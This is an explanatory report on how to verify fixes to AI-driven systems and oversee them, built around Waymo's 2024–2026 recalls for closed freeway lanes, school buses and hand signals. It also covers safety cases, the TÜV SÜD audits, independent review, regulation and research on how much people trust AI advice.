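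A small first stage of a rollout detects only common faults. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and 5% of its cars receive an update, the updated cars drive about 100,000 miles a week. A fault that occurs every 20,000 miles would appear about five times in the first week. But Waymo's school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about 18 million miles, or one every 1.5 million. At that rate, the first citation would take about 15 weeks on average. Not every violation led to a citation, and a company that searched its own recordings would find the fault sooner. Even so, a first stage of a week or two would probably have missed it.

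When a repair is released in stages, few of the first cars to receive it will meet the situation that caused the failure. A first stage without incidents therefore mainly shows that the update has caused no common new problem. It takes longer to establish whether the old problem is gone.

### How long a fix has to run

The zero-failure bound determines how long a fixed system must run without a recurrence to show, with 95% confidence, that the fix worked. Showing that the fix reduced the failure rate at all takes as long as the old version would have taken, on average, to fail three times. Showing that it removed at least 90% of failures takes ten times as long.

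The fleet in the earlier example meets 400 closed lanes a week and enters 1% of them. After a fix, it would need these clean runs:

| Claim about the fix | Closed lanes without an entry | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| It reduced the rate of entries | 300 | about 5 days |
| It removed at least 90% of entries | 3,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| It brought the rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 weeks |

Five days without a failure would therefore be some evidence of an improvement, but far from enough to show that the car meets its target. If only 5% of the fleet had the fix, those cars would take 15 weeks to encounter even the 300 closed lanes.

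The calculation also holds only if each encounter with a closed lane is a separate test. If one badly marked closure misleads five cars in a night, the company has learned about only one closure. Repeated trips past the same well-marked closure also add little evidence. If the 400 weekly encounters involve only 80 different closures, the waiting times could be up to five times as long. Testers can shorten the wait by setting out many different cone layouts on a track, but the fix also has to work at real closures.

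### The closed-lane recalls

Thirteen Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones in April and May 2026, according to the filing for recall 26E035 with NHTSA. Six did so in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, after the software failed to recognise signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its operations handled planned closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The measures taken after Phoenix had not addressed this way of entering a closed lane.

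Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight than other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down limits the harm even if the car enters the zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June.

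The entries later resumed. The next recall filing, 26E086, describes eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

Before October, the June fix would have looked successful by the rule above. The 13 earlier entries happened on three days in just over five weeks. If each of those days counts as one failure, the old software would have failed about eight times in the 14 weeks between the resumption and 1 October. Press accounts of the filing mention no entries in those weeks. If the update had done nothing, the chance of having no entries in that time would be less than 1 in 1,000.

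There are several possible explanations. The cars may have met different kinds of closure in the autumn, or a later release may have undone part of the fix. Waymo had also extended freeway rides to Austin in September, and the November recall included its sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. A clean record from June to September provided little evidence about cities, cars and closures it didn't include.

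The sources disagree about the final entries. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports three entries in Burlingame on separate occasions, while CBS News describes a single incident. The three entries that AutoSpies dates to 9 November could be the same event or another one. The date matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Entries after that update would be evidence that it was not enough, rather than part of the reason for it.

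On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department pointed out that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. It will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

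The Straits Times reported that, according to Waymo, the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. But 11 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries.

### The other Waymo recalls

Waymo has filed at least eight recalls:

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
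|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wrong prediction of how a towed vehicle would move | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024 | Poor response to poles | 672 | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles | 1,212 | Software update, finished before the recall |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Hotfix in November 2025, now under investigation |
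| May 2026 | Driving on into flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Restricted use, with the final remedy still in development at filing |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update in June, followed by further entries |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with the remedy still in development |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | Software updates from September to November 2026 |

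A recall's filing date may not show when the fault became known or when cars were repaired. Waymo filed the recall over gates and chains on 12 May 2025, but it concerned software from before the release of 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA had been investigating since May 2024, after reports of 22 incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

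The crash that led to the hand-signal recall happened on 8 May 2026. After crossing vehicles hid the officer, the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet six months later, on 6 November.

### How often to update

A quick repair ends a known danger sooner, but it leaves less time to find new faults in the update. A rough calculation, shown here with invented figures, can help with the decision. Suppose a fault causes two dangerous events a week, and four more weeks of testing would lower the chance of releasing a serious regression from 10% to 2%. Waiting would allow eight more events. If a regression typically caused 40 events before anyone removed it, the extra testing would prevent 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 events on average, so the company should release the fix now. If a regression typically caused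 200 events, the testing would prevent 16 on average, and the company should wait.

Nobody knows these numbers well, least of all the harm from a regression that nobody has discovered. Restricting use makes the decision easier because it reduces the harm done by waiting. A taxi company that has stopped driving on freeways can test a fix for closed lanes for months without endangering road workers. A hospital that switches off a faulty sepsis model also gains time, but its patients lose the model's correct warnings.

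The size of an update matters as well as its timing. If a new fault appears after an update with only one change, engineers know where to look. The school-bus hotfix arrived with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. These may have made the cars safer, but they make it harder to tell which change worked. But a company that releases every change separately has to repeat its tests more often, and it collects less evidence on each version before the next replaces it.

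### Approving updates in advance

Car makers in the US can change their driving software without prior approval. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance and that manufacturers certify their own compliance. A medical device manufacturer, however, usually needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. These reviews would slow down regular retraining of a model, even if every retraining followed the same procedure.

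A *predetermined change control plan* addresses this. The manufacturer describes certain future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan includes a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

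As an invented example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model might ask for permission to retrain it every six months on recent adult patients, using the same inputs. The protocol could require a test on 500 new sepsis cases whose labels two clinicians have checked. To pass, the new version would have to catch at least as many cases as the old one and miss no more than 5 that the old one caught. Suppose the old version catches 400 cases, and the new one catches 22 that the old one missed but misses 12 that it caught. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 82%, but the 12 lost cases exceed the limit, so the manufacturer can't release the update under the plan. To use the model for children or have it recommend antibiotics, the manufacturer would need a new application, whatever the test results.

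A plan like this makes the manufacturer choose its pass marks before it sees the results, when it has less reason to make them lenient. But the FDA approves a procedure without seeing the models it will produce, so a weakness in the protocol could affect every later version. For instance, if the 500 test cases all came from large teaching hospitals, each update could pass while getting worse at small rural ones.

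Such plans are also better suited to planned improvements than to repairs. A manufacturer can foresee that it will retrain on new data, but it usually can't describe the fix for a fault it hasn't yet discovered. If the sepsis model's requirements turned out to define sepsis incorrectly, the retraining plan would not cover the correction, and the manufacturer would have to work out whether the FDA needed to review the correction first.

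## Making the safety case and having outsiders check it

Before a driverless taxi goes onto freeways, or back onto them, someone has to judge whether the test results, proofs, monitoring data and repairs show that the car is safe. The usual way to present the reasoning is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some industries adopted safety cases after disasters, as when Britain required offshore oil operators to write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

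### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that people can trust as fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a car recognised all 60 cone layouts on a test track. The argument that it therefore recognises closed lanes in general assumes that road crews use layouts like those 60. A careful engineer writes down that assumption and the reasons to doubt it.

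For the taxi in the earlier examples, the top claim could be that the service is acceptably safe in named cities, on streets and on freeways at up to 100 km/h. Each hazard then gets a branch. The branch for "the car does not enter closed lanes" needs a number, so it uses the earlier limit of one entry per 10,000 closures. The figures here are invented:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
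|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognition:** the car recognises a closed lane 150 metres ahead | 60 layouts on a track and 30,000 simulated closures, with no misses | Road crews use similar layouts | Crews in a new city may space cones differently |
| **Response:** it then leaves the lane or stops before the first cone | Simulations that give the planner the true cone positions | The road allows braking at 4 m/s² | Stopping in fast traffic is also a hazard |
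| **Containment:** if it enters anyway, it slows down and alerts staff | Staged entries on a track | The car detects that it is inside | A car that missed the cones may miss this too |
| **Record:** the fleet stays below the limit | 30,000 real closures in 75 weeks, with no entries | Somebody detects every entry | The car does not log a closure it failed to recognise |

Now suppose that one car enters a closed lane at night by driving between widely spaced cones. A replay shows that it detected every cone but treated the gaps as open road. The track results are still true, but they no longer support the recognition claim, because the assumption that connects them to real roads is false. The record claim fails too, because one entry in 30,000 closures raises the upper limit on the rate from 1 to about 1.6 in 10,000. The fleet would need another 44 weeks without an entry to bring it back down.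 The response claim still stands for now, because the planner received no signal that the lane was closed.

The company then has to redo part of the case:

1. Remove freeways from the top claim, and take the cars off them.
2. Compare the 60 layouts with road agencies' plans to find out what else is missing.
3. Repair the software and repeat the recognition, response and containment tests, because retraining can break any of them.
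4. Look for other branches that rely on the same assumption, such as the one for cones around a school crossing.
5. Start the 75-week record again for the new version.

A team under pressure may easily skip the second step, adding only the layout that caused the incident, passing the new test and declaring the branch repaired. For example, Waymo's response to the closed ramps in Phoenix did not cover the way its cars entered a closed lane in California a month later.

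A long safety case can also look stronger than it is. If a top claim depends on 20 independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36%. If the sub-claims are not independent, that chance could be as low as zero.

Traditional safety cases assume that the design stays fixed between approvals. Lee and colleagues note that this assumption fails for AI systems that change often, especially when a product's owner relies on another company's model and does not control its updates. They propose linking claims to live measurements. In the taxi example, a detected entry would automatically mark the record claim as unsupported, so the problem would not go unnoticed until the next review.

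### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products that lists the topics a safety case has to cover. Favarò and colleagues point out that it leaves companies free to choose how to build and present the argument. It also sets no pass mark for driving, so two companies could both follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in more detail. It has six stages, which would look like this for a network that recognises closed lanes:

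1. **Scope.** Engineers establish what the network does within the car and which safety requirements it has to help meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements for the network, such as a maximum miss rate in rain.
3. **Data.** They show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, for example across night and day.
4. **Training.** They record and justify the choice of network and how they trained it.
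5. **Verification.** They test the network on data that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They check that it works inside the car, and monitor whether the earlier assumptions still hold.

Each AMLAS stage produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case. At the data stage, a reviewer should ask about unusual cone layouts. But AMLAS starts from the requirements of the whole system, so it offers less protection against faults like the school-bus one, which came from an interaction between features and a gap in the requirements.

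### Waymo's method and the TÜV SÜD audits

The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues explain the argument for this claim. Each test method has a claim with a pass criterion and two sub-claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that the method gives credible evidence that the cars meet it. The supporting arguments go into a table with columns for context, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. The last two columns are meant to reduce confirmation bias, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized in safety cases. A team separate from the testers writes the case. The testers check the text, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

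The paper's worked example shows why the limitations column matters. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests measure how well a car responds when another road user creates a conflict. A car that drives into a closed lane creates the conflict itself, so even perfect test results would not support the closed-lane branch. Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", so readers cannot check how Waymo filled that gap.

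In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing two of its programmes. This is Waymo's own account:

| | Safety case programme | Remote assistance programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the case, with staff interviews to check that people follow them | Training and working practices, with a site visit of several days |
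| What they compared it with | An industry consortium's best practice and ISO 15026-2, a standard on assurance cases | The same consortium's best practice for remote assistance |
| Result | Met both | Met it |

Waymo does not claim that the auditors tested the cars, repeated any analysis or decided whether the evidence was strong enough for release. It also does not report how often remote agents gave wrong answers, or how long cars would wait if hundreds requested help at once. Favarò and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system).

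According to Waymo (2024), TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police and firefighters, which covers training and contact with emergency services. A company can train officers well and still have cars that lose track of an officer, so the review does not conflict with the 2026 recall over hand signals.

Gatik, which makes driverless delivery trucks, hired TÜV SÜD and others to audit its safety case and said it would publish the findings, according to Tech Brew (2024).

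### What the audits could have shown about later failures

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in the same month as the audit announcement. A process audit could have established whether the company had a claim about roadworks, whether anyone had listed its limitations, and whether a new incident would trigger a review. But discovering that the software would misread a particular arrangement of cones would have required driving, simulation or a close review of the training data.

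The remote assistance audit has a similar limit. Two months after the audit, the remote agent gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. That one error does not prove that the training was poor, because well-trained people also make mistakes. To judge the programme, outsiders would need the error rate on similar questions, which an audit of training practices does not provide.

The audits probably also overlapped with the school-bus fault, which Waymo was repairing that autumn. The fault is mixed evidence about the process, which let it through but also detected it and produced an update within weeks. Violations continued after the update.

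A process audit would be more informative after a failure. Auditors could check which claim in the safety case each freeway incident contradicted, when somebody changed the case, and who approved the return to freeways. If the case stayed the same through 13 entries in the spring, it probably had little influence on decisions.

### Koopman's case for independent oversight

Koopman argues in *Independence and Safety* that safety does not happen without independent oversight. He wrote this before the audits, so he was not judging them. In his example, an assessor works for a head of engineering whose bonus depends on an on-time release and who will fire the assessor for saying no. Good intentions offer little protection in that situation. Stock options that lose their value if the company misses its deadline can have the same effect, even if nobody threatens the assessor.

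ISO 26262 defines independence by a reviewer's place in the company, and its strictest level requires someone from a different department. Koopman considers that too weak and calls a review independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular result. UL 4600, which he helped write, requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their competence. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A consultant can help prepare a safety case or assess it, but loses independence by doing both.

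The people who write Waymo's safety case are separate from those who own the tests, but the test owners are among its reviewers, and everyone involved works for Waymo. TÜV SÜD is outside the company, though companies normally pay for audits like these and choose their scope. Koopman also asks what happens when a reviewer says no. Reviewers who can block a release have far more power than those whose reports managers can ignore. Waymo's announcement describes completed audits but mentions no continuing right for TÜV SÜD to stop a release.

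The audits therefore answer part of his objection, since competent outsiders did examine the process, but they do not provide ongoing oversight of a fleet whose software keeps changing. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counts the freeway construction zones as the third problem that Waymo tried and failed to fix quickly. After the school-bus violations, Koopman asked whether outsiders should help decide when a fleet must stand down. He suggested a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would lead to a suspension or bar the cars from driving in certain conditions.

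A company could limit outside reviewers to deciding when it may lift a restriction. A delay in that decision costs the company money but does not expose anyone to the original fault. Outside reviewers know less about the software, and a veto over every update would let them delay repairs as well as bad releases. That would be a serious problem if a hotfix had to wait a month for approval.

### What authorities require

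EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the section of the EU AI Act that includes Article 15. They cover certain aviation domains first and could later extend to others. When EASA described its recent work in September 2026, it listed no second proposal of this kind, but it advised authorities to work out which documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and what to leave to an independent assessor.

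Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, so it does not require a backup in every case. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The later date would probably apply to an insulin controller. Cars and aircraft have their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

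The UN's forum for vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving that is broader than its existing one on lane keeping. The draft would require a safety case and let authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety. The forum aimed to adopt it in June 2026. The regulation would not bind Waymo in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

California changed its rules for autonomous vehicles in 2026. Police can now cite the company for a car's traffic violations, and the company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also add stricter safety criteria for permits, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting. Orders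 to avoid an area help only if an official knows about the danger and issues one, so they would not have prevented most entries into ordinary roadworks.

The rules also allow testing of driverless heavy trucks for the first time. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers whose jobs are at stake, has sued to have the truck regulations repealed, arguing that the state adopted them without properly studying the consequences (Teamsters, 2026).

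Access to evidence and the power to stop a service do not always go together:

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Permit applications, required reports and evidence of repairs | Driverless cars in California, on all roads or some |
| California Public Utilities Commission | The passenger safety plan | Paid passenger service in California |
| NHTSA | Recall filings, crash reports and what it demands in an investigation | It can order a recall across the US |
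| NTSB | Evidence from the incidents it investigates | Nothing, since it only makes recommendations |
| EASA | Design and test evidence before approval | It can ground a type of aircraft in Europe |
| The public | Recall filings, crash data and company summaries | Nothing directly |

One authority can approve part of a service shortly before another restricts the service. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. Three months later, the DMV barred the cars from freeways. These decisions are compatible because the first covered a plan for protecting passengers and the second concerned how the cars handle cones. But a rider who heard only about the approval could mistake it for a judgement on the driving.

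Potter notes that the DMV imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit. Control of the permit gives the DMV strong leverage, because Waymo has to produce evidence before the restriction ends. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) would use that leverage earlier, by having regulators ask before approval whether competent and independent auditors have passed the applicant's safety case.

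Europe also has gaps in oversight. In *Europe's robotaxi expansion risks lack of safety oversight* (March 2026), the road safety group ETSC warned that companies were moving faster than the bodies that should investigate crashes. Waymo planned to start a paid trial in London in September, but Britain's promised independent road crash investigator was not yet operating.

### Evidence that raises trust and evidence that corrects it

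Surveys find low trust in AI in both fields. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and about six in ten said they would be afraid. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI. These figures measure feelings about whole technologies, not whether people trust a good sepsis model more than a bad one, which is what matters for warranted trust.

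An invented example shows the difference. A model gives a doctor 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| What the doctor has been given | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 of 80 | 13 of 20 |
| A certificate | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 |
| A description of where the model fails | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 |

The doctor trusts the system most when given the certificate, but then follows nearly all of its wrong advice. With the description, the doctor trusts the system less and makes much better decisions.

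In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Participants judged descriptions of AI systems, so the study could not show whether the label helped them judge when to rely on a system. If a label raised trust in weak systems as much as in strong ones, it would make overtrust worse.

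Error rates seem more useful, at least when people can compare them with experience. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that both a model's stated accuracy and the performance people then saw affected how much they trusted it. People may notice that a stated figure is misleading if they can see the model's mistakes, but a passenger will almost never see a rare failure, so a misleading figure could go uncorrected for years.

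People also cannot tell from a single overall figure which answers to doubt. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more in the cases where it was more reliable, but explaining individual predictions did not. The confidence scores did not make people's final decisions more accurate, partly because people had little knowledge of their own to add when the model's confidence was low.

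Explanations also failed to protect clinicians from a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
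| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations marked the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so they could have revealed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features. They brought a small improvement, which could have been due to chance. The study used written cases rather than real patients, but a hospital should not count on explanations to expose a faulty model.

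Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that driverless car companies should be more open about their cars' limitations, to help passengers judge how much to trust the cars. The experiments give that advice some support if the limitations are specific. A warning that "this car does not yet handle freeway roadworks reliably" would lower trust only for the situations the car handles badly, whereas "no system is perfect" could lower it for every situation.

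People can also generalize too far from their own experience. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that sped through a freeway construction zone with police behind it. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the company gave him three free rides, and he was not sure he would use them. The trip gave him good reason to distrust the cars on freeways, but it was much weaker evidence about city streets, and the free rides were not evidence about safety in either setting.

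Waymo could give riders better evidence by publishing how many closed lanes its cars encounter, how many they enter, and which software version they were running. Few passengers would read the figures, but journalists, insurers and regulators would. A rise in entries could then lower trust before another recall.
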